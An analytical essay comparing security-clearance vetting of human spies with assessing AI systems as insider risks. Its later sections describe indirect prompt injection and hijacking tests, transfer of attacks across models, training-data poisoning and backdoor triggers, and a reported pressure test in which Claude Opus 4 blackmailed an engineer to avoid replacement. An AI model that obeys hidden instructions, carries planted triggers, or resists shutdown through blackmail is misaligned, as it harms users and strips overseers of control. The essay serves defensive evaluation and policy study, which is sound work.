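Mitigating conditions could in principle separate the few dangerous people from the many harmless ones, but there is even less evidence that they do. ODNI's reviewers found studies of whether people who had resolved their financial problems were likely to get into trouble again, but none on whether they were less likely to violate security. The rule that a repayment plan reduces the security risk therefore rests on a sensible but untested assumption.

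ODNI's synthesis defends adjudication in more modest terms. It says there is no reasonable prospect that adjudicators will admit only trustworthy people, and it describes adjudication as one layer of security alongside physical and technical protections and counterintelligence. On this view, an adjudicator can help by screening out some bad risks, as long as nobody relies on the clearance alone.

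### What moves people to spy?

Even if the flags do little to predict who will spy, the motives of known spies may show whether the guidelines cover the relevant motives. The best public data are in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), which updated the 2008 report and covered 209 people. Most were convicted of espionage or a related offence, but some defected, died or received immunity before a trial.

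Coders assigned each spy one main motive. Herbig defines divided loyalties as putting another country or cause before the United States. Disgruntlement means resentment, usually about treatment at work, and ingratiation is roughly the desire to please someone.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
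| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Herbig acknowledges that these judgements are subjective. The coders worked mainly from published accounts, and spies tend to describe their own motives generously. A 2006 analysis of American spies by Herbig and Heuer found that money was apparently the sole motive in 56 percent of cases. In the 2017 report, it was the sole motive for 53 of the 209, or 25 percent. Newer cases explain only part of the difference, because the 2017 figure for spies who began before 1990 is still just 32 percent. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the large differences between motives are probably real.

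Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 American spies in Herbig's data, and none of those five began spying after 1979. Counting secondary motives, it played a part in only 11 cases. Yet it is prominent in popular accounts of espionage. The best known of these is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the acronym to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. A KGB officer would naturally think about what he could use to recruit someone, but most of the spies in Herbig's data were not recruited by an officer.

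Herbig could tell whether 207 people had volunteered or been recruited. Of these, 120 volunteered, friends or relatives recruited 30, and foreign intelligence services recruited 57. Only about 28 percent of these cases therefore fit the assumption behind much reasoning about vulnerability, that a foreign agent looks for a weakness and exploits it. An agency can still try to identify potential volunteers by looking for people who need money or have a grievance, but it is then judging what a person might choose to do rather than what others could do to her.

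Herbig also recorded personal problems in the six months or so before someone began to spy, though much of this information is missing. At least 68 of the 209 had trouble with debt, and at least 36 seemed greedy. Only two had faced a threat to themselves or their families. On this evidence, debt belongs in the guidelines. Foreman's applicant lost his clearance because somebody might threaten his relatives abroad, but such threats look very rare among known spies.

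The scenario could still be important, because somebody who gives in to a threat against his mother may be less likely to get caught, and agencies may refuse many of the people in that position. Manipulation and inducement are also easier to find in Herbig's cases than threats. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, met a businessman called Tai Shen Kuo in 2006. Nobody threatened Bergersen, but Kuo skilfully exploited his weaknesses. Kuo paid for restaurants and trips to Las Vegas, covered Bergersen's gambling there, and held out the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm. In return, Bergersen gave him classified information about arms sales to Taiwan. Bergersen believed it was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was passing it to China.

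Benjamin Bishop was a contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret/SCI clearance. In 2011, at 59, he began a relationship with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student and was soon answering her research questions with classified information. He was supposed to report his foreign contacts, so he changed her name on the forms to a man's. His lawyer said he had acted out of love. Guideline B covers foreign ties like this relationship, and Guideline E covers lies like the false name. But he met her after he had received his clearance, and the reporting system depended on him to tell the truth about the relationship.

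Since 1990, divided loyalties have become almost as common a main motive as money. Herbig suggests that easier travel and communication help people maintain ties abroad, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. Part of the change comes from which cases she counts. Classic espionage, in which someone passes controlled national security information to a foreign government, makes up 78 percent of cases in the most recent group, compared with about 95 percent in the earlier ones. The others include leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and work as an unregistered foreign agent. To the extent that the shift is real, it makes the adjudicator's job harder, because adjudicators can find debts in records but have no positive test for loyalty.

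When they began, 62 of the 209 people also held no security clearance, including 43 percent of the most recent group. About a third of the 62 relied on an accomplice with access to classified information. Others passed unclassified material, or secrets they remembered from a former job. A perfect clearance system would not have stopped people who never had to apply for a clearance, though it might have stopped their accomplices.

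### Predisposition and stress

Debt, drinking and resentment are far too common to explain espionage alone. The critical-path model, which Shaw and Sellers set out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), tries to explain why a few people with such problems betray their employers while most don't. Their article appeared in the CIA's journal and covers sabotage and workplace violence as well as espionage. The model has four elements, which tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

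1. Predispositions are features that a person brings to the job, such as an alcohol problem, a personality disorder, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with hostile groups.
2. Stressors are events that put pressure on those weaknesses, such as a divorce, a bereavement, a financial crisis or a bad performance review.
3. Concerning behaviours are visible signs of trouble at work, such as arguments with colleagues, unexplained absences or security violations.
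4. Problematic organisational responses are the employer's failures to deal with those signs, either by ignoring them or by reacting so harshly that the person becomes more dangerous.

Suppose an engineer with a history of heavy drinking does good work for ten years. Then her marriage ends, she starts missing meetings, and her manager decides to say nothing. On this model, her risk rises at each stage, but it can also fall. If her manager had helped her get treatment, or a friend had stepped in, she might have left the path. Shaw and Sellers stress that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever carry out a hostile act.

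An official deciding on a first clearance mostly sees predispositions, since the stress that matters may be years away. No background investigation could have predicted the stresses described by Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee convicted of espionage. He said he did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, after his mother had died suddenly.

The fourth element also matters because a refusal or revocation can be a stressor. Brian Orr worked on the network that controls military satellites and had Top Secret clearances. According to Herbig, he lost his access in 2011 and reacted by retiring, taking sensitive technical data with him. He later sold it for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent who he thought represented China. Withdrawing access from a risky person usually protects the secrets he would have seen later, but it may also give him a grievance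 and so a motive to betray those he has already seen.

The model describes many cases well, but the evidence for it, like Herbig's data, lacks a comparison with similar people who never betrayed anyone. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted spies in which 20 had difficulties with alcohol, which is probably well above the rate in most workplaces. They also cite a finding that 92 percent of insiders who gave controlled information to a foreign government had first experienced at least one negative event at work, such as a poor review, a stressful environment or problems with other people. Most people who have worked anywhere for several years could probably name such an event, so without a comparison rate it's unclear how much we can learn from the 92 percent.

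The critical path is also flexible enough to fit almost any case in hindsight. An investigator who looks through ten years of somebody's life for a predisposition, a stressor, a concerning behaviour and an imperfect response from management will usually find all four. Testing the model properly would mean applying it to employees before anyone knew which were spies.

Practitioners have nevertheless kept using and developing the critical pathway model. CREST's *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security* restates it and adds "crime scripts", the steps an insider takes to carry out the act. The Defense Department paid PERSEREC to study whether the predispositions could be used to screen applicants, and the centre's director presented psychological screening of more applicants, if not all, as a fair and efficient way to reduce the risk. As with the flags,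 so few people with the predispositions do any harm that a screen for them would mostly pick out harmless applicants. It seems more useful for deciding whom to support and watch than whom to refuse.

### Ames and the spies who served Cuba

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, is probably the best example of a spy whom the guidelines describe well. Shaw and Sellers report that he had a severe alcohol problem, with many alcohol-related violations before and after he joined the CIA, and that financial stress helped lead him to start spying. He is one of four people in Herbig's data who made a million dollars from espionage.

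Any adjudicator who knew all of this would have had grounds for concern about Ames under the guidelines on alcohol and finances, yet the agency kept him on. It is hard to blame this on the people who weighed the evidence rather than on the criteria, because they would have seen many other officers who drank too much or had money problems, and nearly all of those officers were loyal. The warning signs look much clearer now than they could have before anyone knew he was a spy.

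Ana Montes is a much harder case. She became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and she reported to Cuban intelligence for 17 years because she believed in its cause. According to Herbig, who draws on a federal indictment, she met Marta Velazquez in 1984 while they were studying at Johns Hopkins University. Velazquez was already a Cuban agent and recruited her. In March 1985 they flew to Madrid and then to Prague, and used false passports to reach Cuba, where they trained in secret communications and practiced passing polygraphs. They then went home and built careers in the government, and Montes remained undetected until 2001.

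By this account, Montes was a trained agent within about a year of meeting Velazquez. She had already chosen to work for Cuba, rather than joining the government as a loyal employee and later giving way under pressure. No one needed to blackmail or bribe her, so a search for what might compromise her in future would not have exposed her. An investigator could have caught her only by finding evidence of her choice, such as the trip to Cuba, which she and her handlers had taken care to hide.

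Shaw and Sellers list warning signs for Montes. She had spent summers with her family in Puerto Rico, where her father was an outspoken supporter of independence, and had studied for a year in Madrid, where they suggest Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. (The indictment's account of her recruitment by Velazquez seems better supported.) Later she alienated colleagues and walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. Leaving the meeting was odd, but the other signs would apply to many loyal Americans, and a parent's lawful political views are a particularly bad reason to suspect someone. Montes may have shown signs, but an adjudicator who acted on signs like these would have to refuse a huge number of other people.

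Her case is also hard to reconcile with Shaw and Sellers's claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". She may have been less well adjusted than she appeared, but if the only evidence for that is her spying, the claim can't help identify future spies.

Kendall Myers also spied for Cuba out of conviction. According to Herbig, a Cuban intelligence official recruited Myers and his wife Gwendolyn in the late 1970s and told him to look for work that would give him access to secrets. He joined the State Department permanently in 1985 and eventually held a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. Before that he had killed a teenage girl in a car accident, grown marijuana in the basement with Gwendolyn and taken illegal trips to Cuba. An investigator who found the marijuana might have kept him out, but for a reason unrelated to his aims. The illegal trips would have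 been much better evidence of those aims. Herbig's data end before the case of Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia who pleaded guilty in 2024 to acting as an agent of Cuba.

The statistics may undercount spies like these. Velazquez spied for decades before her case became public in 2013, and the Myerses spied for about 30 years. Heavy drinking or sudden wealth draws attention to a spy, so a disciplined believer who takes no money may be harder to catch. If so, caught spies are more likely to have flags than spies in general, and studies of them make the criteria look better than they are.

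The same problem affects one of Herbig's more encouraging results. She found that 37 percent of spies who began before 1980 had spied for at least five years, compared with 18 percent of those who began after 1989, and called this a "heartening finding". But her data end in 2015, so someone who started in 2005 and was as careful as Velazquez would probably not be in them.

### The would-be spies who never appear

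Defenders of the criteria can reasonably point to a bias in the other direction. All of these studies look at people who became spies, so they leave out anyone who would have sold secrets but was denied a clearance.

A comparison like Thompson's could understate how much debt matters, because agencies have already refused some applicants for being in debt. Suppose that 100 would-be spies apply for clearances, 40 of them with serious debts, and that agencies refuse everyone with serious debts. A researcher who later compares the remaining 60 with other clearance holders will find no serious debts in either group, and might conclude that debt is unrelated to espionage even though the screen stopped 40 percent of the spies. Real agencies refuse only some debtors, so the effect would be smaller. The same problem applies to relatives in hostile countries. Coercion may be rare among known spies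 partly because agencies are strict with people whom a foreign government could coerce.

This is a good reason not to treat the motive data as proof that the criteria are useless, but a much weaker reason to think that they work, because the same data would appear if debt were irrelevant and the 40 refused debtors had all been harmless. One could also defend almost any rule with the same argument. Of the 173 spies in Herbig's data whose sexual orientation was known, seven were gay, and an official in 1960 could have claimed that the number was low because the ban on gay employees was working. Deterrence and self-selection make the data even harder to interpret, since some people with something to hide will never apply.

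Agencies could learn more from the people they approve despite an issue. Adjudicators clear many applicants with mitigated debts or relatives abroad, and researchers could compare their later records with those of similar holders who had no such issues. Espionage is too rare to be the outcome they compare. At the illustrative rate of one spy in 80,000, a study of 100,000 people would include about one spy on average. Researchers would have to use more common outcomes, such as mishandled documents or unreported foreign contacts.

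Such a study would be a fair test of the reliability criteria, because careless people probably mishandle more documents. It would be a much weaker test for people who betray secrets on purpose, who have good reason to follow the rules that their colleagues can see. Kendall Myers, for example, usually memorised what he needed or took notes at work. The few times he took classified documents home, he brought them back the next morning.

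## What would count as a vulnerability in an AI?

The vulnerability criteria cover facts such as a mother in Moscow, a hidden affair or a large debt. An AI has none of these, but outsiders can still get it to act against the people it works for, sometimes just by sending an email. To assess an AI the way an adjudicator assesses an engineer, somebody would have to work out which of its properties make it vulnerable to outsiders.

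In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) made an early attempt to answer this question. Martin once ran the British government's centre for protective security, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They went through the usual checks on a job applicant, such as identity, criminal record, work history, debts and associates, and concluded that none maps directly onto an AI. They offered loose analogies instead. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, is a bit like a CV, and the place where a company developed the model is a bit like nationality. The closest analogy they found for debts and criminal associates was the model's training data.

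The table below applies the same approach to all 13 guidelines.

| Guideline | Nearest counterpart in an AI | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Allegiance | A hidden goal, or a behaviour that somebody planted | It may leave no outward acts for an investigator to find |
| B. Foreign influence | Dependence on a supplier, data source or developer with other interests | Nobody can threaten an AI's relatives |
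| C. Foreign preference | Answers that favour another government's positions | The AI did not choose them as a person chooses to serve abroad |
| D. Sexual behaviour | None | An AI has no private life |
| E. Personal conduct | False statements about its own actions | Some are plain errors, and an AI has no standing in a community to lose |
| F. Finances | A strong objective that it cannot meet by permitted means | No credit file records it |
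| G and H. Alcohol and drugs | Conditions that degrade its judgement, perhaps including very long tasks | The operator chooses the conditions |
| I. Psychological conditions | Stable tendencies, such as telling users what they want to hear | Researchers do not agree on how to interpret personality tests of AI |
| J. Criminal conduct | A record of harmful behaviour in tests or in use | An update can make the record out of date |
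| K. Handling protected information | Leaks and careless handling of data | Close match |
| L. Outside activities | Work for other customers | Separate copies usually do the work |
| M. Use of information technology | Use of systems or permissions beyond those granted | Close match |

Guidelines K and M are the easiest to apply to an AI because they concern what someone does with information and computers at work, which an agency can log for an AI as easily as for an engineer. The vulnerability criteria are the hardest, because most of them depend on something a person has outside work.

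### An objective in place of a debt

Debt can lead to betrayal because the debtor needs something that she can't get honestly. An AI agent could be in a similar position if its operator tells it to finish a task that its permissions don't allow. An outsider could then offer the help it needs to get around the restriction, much as a foreign intelligence officer offers money to somebody in debt.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to finding and fixing the problem. If the objective came from the operator, the operator already knows about it and can change the task, whereas an adjudicator can't pay off an engineer's loan. But if the model acquired the objective in training and doesn't reveal it, the assessor has no equivalent of a credit report to consult. An assessor would therefore tend to find the objectives that are easy to remove and miss the hidden ones.

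Substance use has an even looser counterpart. Guideline G is concerned with impaired judgement, and an AI's judgement might also get worse in some conditions, such as towards the end of a very long task. Guideline H is also concerned with disregard for law, which does not carry over, because an engineer who smokes marijuana has chosen to break a rule and an agent that has been running for three days has made no such choice. The agent's operator can also stop it and start again with a fresh copy.

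An AI can't be blackmailed with exposure, since there is nobody whose good opinion it would lose. Somebody could still threaten to delete or retrain it, and pressure tests could check whether such threats change its behaviour.

### Proposals to treat AI systems as insiders

Several people have nevertheless proposed applying personnel security to AI. The most direct proposal is *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. It recommends that the government adapt the measures it uses for cleared staff, including the adjudicative guidelines and continuous vetting.

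Their case starts with access. The Pentagon has put AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. Yet most rules on insider threats define an insider as a person, or as personnel, so they may not cover a model with the same access. The memo would have agencies do three things:

- test each model adversarially in the setting where they plan to use it, to learn whether it can and would misuse its access
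- monitor it continuously, and promptly report and block harmful actions
- add controls that would prevent damage even if the model got past the tests and the monitoring

Agencies would also define which behaviours disqualify a model, and would withdraw its access and hold a formal review if they found one.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That is plausible for the damage, because a leaked war plan is equally harmful whoever leaks it, but much less plausible for the causes, which most of the 13 guidelines are about. The memo does not adapt the guidelines on debt or foreign relatives to AI. It mainly adopts the clearance system's procedures: checks before access, monitoring afterwards, and revocation.

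*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) is more explicit about the difference. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, writes that AI models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. But she thinks an AI with access and some discretion is still in an insider's position. Her example is an AI that helps draft intelligence assessments. The CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that the agency expected to have such a system within a couple of years. It could do harm without leaking anything, by leaving important reports out of a summary.

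Graves wants each agency to employ an AI counterintelligence officer, who would check:

- which data each AI agent has touched, and which reports it helped to write
- whether it behaves differently in high-stakes work than in routine work
- whether its visible answers match what technical inspection suggests is happening inside it
- whether it is still trustworthy after changes in its training, in its mission or in the known threats

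The last check is her version of periodic reinvestigation, to which she adds a duty for the agency. If an AI turns out to have distorted its work, the developer can repair the model, but only the agency can work out which assessments it needs to reopen.

Martin and Mercer would divide the checks into those done before an organisation decides to trust the system and those done after. The first group includes tests of honesty, and might one day include a register of wrongdoing by AI systems, kept by a body such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The second includes monitoring for unusual behaviour and having models from several vendors check one another's work.

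Industry bodies have started to use similar language. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, says in an issue brief that agents deployed inside an organisation can pose insider threats. *The Authority Gap*, from ASIS International, a trade association for security managers, goes further and describes agents as open to "defection or recruitment by adversaries". "Recruitment" is a misleading word for what outsiders do to AI agents today. Recruiting a person usually means giving her a reason to help, but an attacker can take control of an AI agent without giving it one.

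### Instructions hidden in what an AI reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page, code file or other material that an AI will read while working for someone else. If the AI follows the instructions, the attacker has hijacked it. Researchers call the attack indirect because the attacker never talks to the AI.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why hijacking works. An agent usually receives its developer's instructions and the documents it is working on as one input, with no firm separation between what it should obey and what it should only read. The agent can therefore treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction.

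Coercion and bribery both depend on what the target cares about, so an adjudicator can look for parents abroad or unpaid bills. A prompt injection doesn't depend on what the AI cares about, because it exploits the same tendency to follow instructions that makes the AI useful. Judge Harvey's decision about the engineer from Russia is a partial parallel, since the engineer's loyalty to his family was both a virtue and the reason for denying him a clearance. But Harvey could point to particular relatives, whereas every AI agent that reads outside material is exposed to prompt injection to some degree.

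An AI's exposure to manipulation can be measured by experiment, which is a big advantage over human vetting. Agencies don't repeatedly try to recruit applicants to see how often they give in. CAISI's basic method is to give an AI agent a legitimate task, put a malicious instruction in the material it has to read, and count how often the agent follows it.

The result of a test depends heavily on how good the attackers are, and a test that uses only existing attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. When CAISI tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had held back.

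Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The agent therefore probably resisted some tasks nearly every time and gave way easily on others, so the average doesn't show how vulnerable it was to each task. CAISI also points out that the tasks differ in importance, since sending a stranger a harmless email matters much less than running a malicious program.

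### How much the models differ

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. In the hijacking tests, agents working on a user's task encountered malicious instructions designed to divert them from it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

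The factor of 12 is large, but an agency deciding whether to use a model also needs the underlying rates. It could mean 60 percent against 5 percent, or 6 percent against 0.5 percent, and a model with a 5 percent rate would need quite different precautions from one with a 0.5 percent rate. NIST's announcement gave only the ratio, and it also quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That political framing makes independent tests worth looking for, though it doesn't justify rejecting the measurement.

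The security company Gray Swan, with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers, ran a public competition to hijack AI agents. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, an assistant had to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make it mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary.

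In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In personnel security, agencies depend on people to report approaches from foreigners, and SEAD 4 gives credit to those who do so promptly. A hijacked agent that returns a normal-looking summary makes no such report, so its user has no obvious reason to check the logs.

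The attackers succeeded against every model at least once. Their success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so an agency can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

Even a 0.5 percent success rate is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts would give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would give more than 99 percent. Independence is a simplification, but successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the participants were not obviously running out of ideas.

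Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn of a conversation, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they could not adapt to the agent's replies over several turns. An intelligence service with years to prepare might also do better than people competing for a prize, so the figures are probably not an upper limit on what a state could achieve.

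### One weakness, many copies

The competition also exposed a difference from human vulnerability that seems at least as important as the success rates. An attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on other copies in the same setting, and it may work on different models too. Learning that one engineer has gambling debts, by contrast, does not help a foreign intelligence officer recruit her colleague.

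Gray Swan retested 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that some attacks transfer because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

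Wrongly clearing one engineer is a single mistake, but an agency that wrongly clears a model may repeat the mistake in every office that uses it. Before relying on a second model as a check, the agency must also find out whether the same attack would defeat both. This is a problem for the suggestion that models from different vendors should monitor one another.

### Newer tests

Results like these go out of date quickly because attackers learn. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as destroyed data and unintended payments.

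A later CAISI evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, covered capability and cost but not hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did cover hijacking. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, so its parameters are published and anyone can run it.

The test put each model in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents. Each of four malicious tasks was delivered through each of these three routes. For each pairing of task and route, CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

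CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, with only one task and one route. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist the attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The comparison may somewhat favour the American models, because CAISI tested them with their developers' additional safeguards. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the results might differ on Z.ai's service.

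An assessor who stopped after the public attacks would have recorded a success rate of zero, which looks like a clean file. Such tests can show only whether a given amount of effort found a vulnerability, not that a model has none. Reporting how much effort an attack takes would probably be more useful. SEAD 4 has no similar measure for people, because nobody knows how large a bribe a particular engineer would refuse.

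The results also apply only to a particular setup. The engineer keeps the same clearance after moving to another desk, but the same model may be much easier to hijack if an agency removes a safeguard or lets it read email from strangers. The agency can therefore sensibly approve a model only together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and sources of information.

### Ties to a supplier

A foreign government may be able to influence a model by putting pressure on the company that made it, much as it might put pressure on a person through their family. The company could have shaped the model during training. If it also runs the model for customers, it may see the data they send and can change the model later.

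An agency can remove some of these levers. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, as CAISI did with the Chinese models it tested, it need not send data to the developer or let the developer control updates. The Afghan applicant whom Judge Foreman refused had no comparable way to protect his mother from the Taliban. But running the model on its own servers does not let the agency undo anything that happened in training.

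There is some evidence that a developer's surroundings influence its models. NIST reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The cause could be Chinese law, the developer's choices or the models' training text. Repeating such narratives would matter a great deal in a model that summarises intelligence about China, but it does not show that the model would send secrets to Beijing.

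The hijacking result does not show that either. A criminal gang could exploit an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email as easily as a Chinese official could. A model's origin is also a poor guide to how easily someone can hijack it. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers had their highest success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the field included Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. This does not contradict CAISI's finding about DeepSeek, because CAISI did not include Gemini among the American models it compared. The competition result suggests that an agency should test for hijacking directly and treat supplier ties as a separate concern.

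Supplier ties also affect what an agency would learn after something went wrong. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. It also reports that Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and said future findings would appear in state databases. It infers that the government may prevent Chinese developers from disclosing problems even when they want to. That inference seems reasonable, though one removed list is weak evidence.

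Domestic suppliers also have their own interests. Martin and Mercer observe that training models to be helpful tends to push them towards pleasing the customer, and cite research that found this tendency in nearly all mainstream models. A company might gain from this, since people like to be agreed with, but an intelligence agency needs analysts who will tell it when it is wrong.

### A model altered before anyone assessed it

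Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to create a behaviour that the developer did not intend. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the model's input. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where almost anyone can publish, so how practical an attack is depends largely on how much of that text the attacker would have to control.

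Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionately more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same across all model sizes.

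The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the documents, he would have had to plant about 43 times as many in the largest set as in the smallest. If he needs only a fixed number, the share he has to poison falls to about one forty-third. A developer therefore can't count on the size of a training set to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that adapts a model to particular uses.

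These models were much smaller than the leading ones, so the pattern may not hold at larger sizes. The experiments show that poisoning is feasible, but they don't show that anyone has poisoned a model that a government uses.

For an assessor, a poisoned model is a different problem from one that outsiders can hijack. Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst, had weaknesses that a stranger could exploit after he had access to secrets. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she started at the Defense Intelligence Agency. A hijacking test is meant to detect an AI like Bergersen, but an AI like Montes might pass it easily, because a model can resist strangers' instructions and still have a planted response to one particular trigger. Whoever planted the backdoor would presumably prefer a model that nobody else could control.

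More testing of the same kind would not help much. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10 million billion possible sequences, so testers who tried a billion at random would have a one in 10 million chance of finding the right one. Further training may not remove the behaviour either. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to act maliciously in secret, and some of the deception survived later efforts to correct it.

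The assessor would need something closer to a background investigation, covering where the training data came from, who could add to it, and who controlled the model between training and delivery. Graves points out that an AI is more open to this kind of inquiry than a person, since investigators can study its training data and partly inspect its internal activity. But a few bad documents are very hard to find among hundreds of billions of words, and the developer holds most of the records, so an agency worried about the developer would have to rely on it for evidence.

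Unlike Montes, most known spies turned only after they had joined, but nobody has enough cases to say whether the same is true of AI. The line between before and after entering service is also less clear for an AI, because a developer can retrain a model that is already in use, and new training data gives an attacker a new opportunity. An agency that approved the spring version of a model has not assessed the autumn version, even if both have the same name. A hidden goal could also arise by accident in training, without an attacker, and a hijacking test could miss it just as it could miss a backdoor.

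## How do AI systems behave under pressure?

A hijacking test shows whether an agent will follow a stranger's instructions, but not whether it will misbehave without being told to when it has something to gain. Adjudicators have the same worry about an engineer who owes $60,000, and they can only guess how she would act if her creditors pressed her for payment. Researchers can put an AI model in a similar position and see what it does. This is a pressure test, an experiment that exposes an AI system to a threat, conflict or temptation.

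### One change at a time

Suppose a developer wants to know whether deadlines make an agent more likely to break rules. The developer gives the agent a task and some tools, forbids one of the tools, and runs the task 1,000 times with no deadline and 1,000 times with an hour left, keeping everything else the same. If the agent uses the forbidden tool in 20 of the runs without a deadline and 150 of the runs with one, its rate of misconduct has risen from 2 to 15 percent, and the deadline is almost certainly the cause.

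The developer needs many runs because a model's output depends partly on chance. It also has to change one pressure at a time, because if it adds a deadline and a threat of replacement together, it can't tell which mattered. It would therefore run four versions of the task: one with neither pressure, one with only the deadline, one with only the threat, and one with both.

A model starts each run in the same state, with no memory of earlier runs unless the experimenter supplies it, so an experimenter can repeat the same test hundreds of times. No agency could do this with an applicant. It would have to threaten the engineer's job or family convincingly, watch what she did, then erase her memory and start again each time. Even one trial would be cruel, and she would probably recognize the second as a test. An agency could put 1,000 different engineers through a simulated crisis, but it would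 learn about engineers in general and very little about her.

### An office assistant that turned to blackmail

The best-known pressure test comes from the 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the report in which the developer describes its tests of the model. The test cast the model as an office assistant. According to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail*, the assistant learned that another system would soon replace it and found emails about the engineer behind the change. It resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs, far more often than earlier versions had.

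In clearance cases, the worry is usually that somebody will blackmail the employee. Here the AI was in the employee's role and did the blackmailing itself. The pressure came from an ordinary decision by its employer, not from a foreign agent's request.

The 84 percent applies to a scenario that gave the model few options. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, and turned to harmful ones when the scenario offered no other option. It also objected more if its replacement did not share its values. The scenario could therefore involve pressure from both a threat to the model's existence and a conflict between its aims and its successor's.

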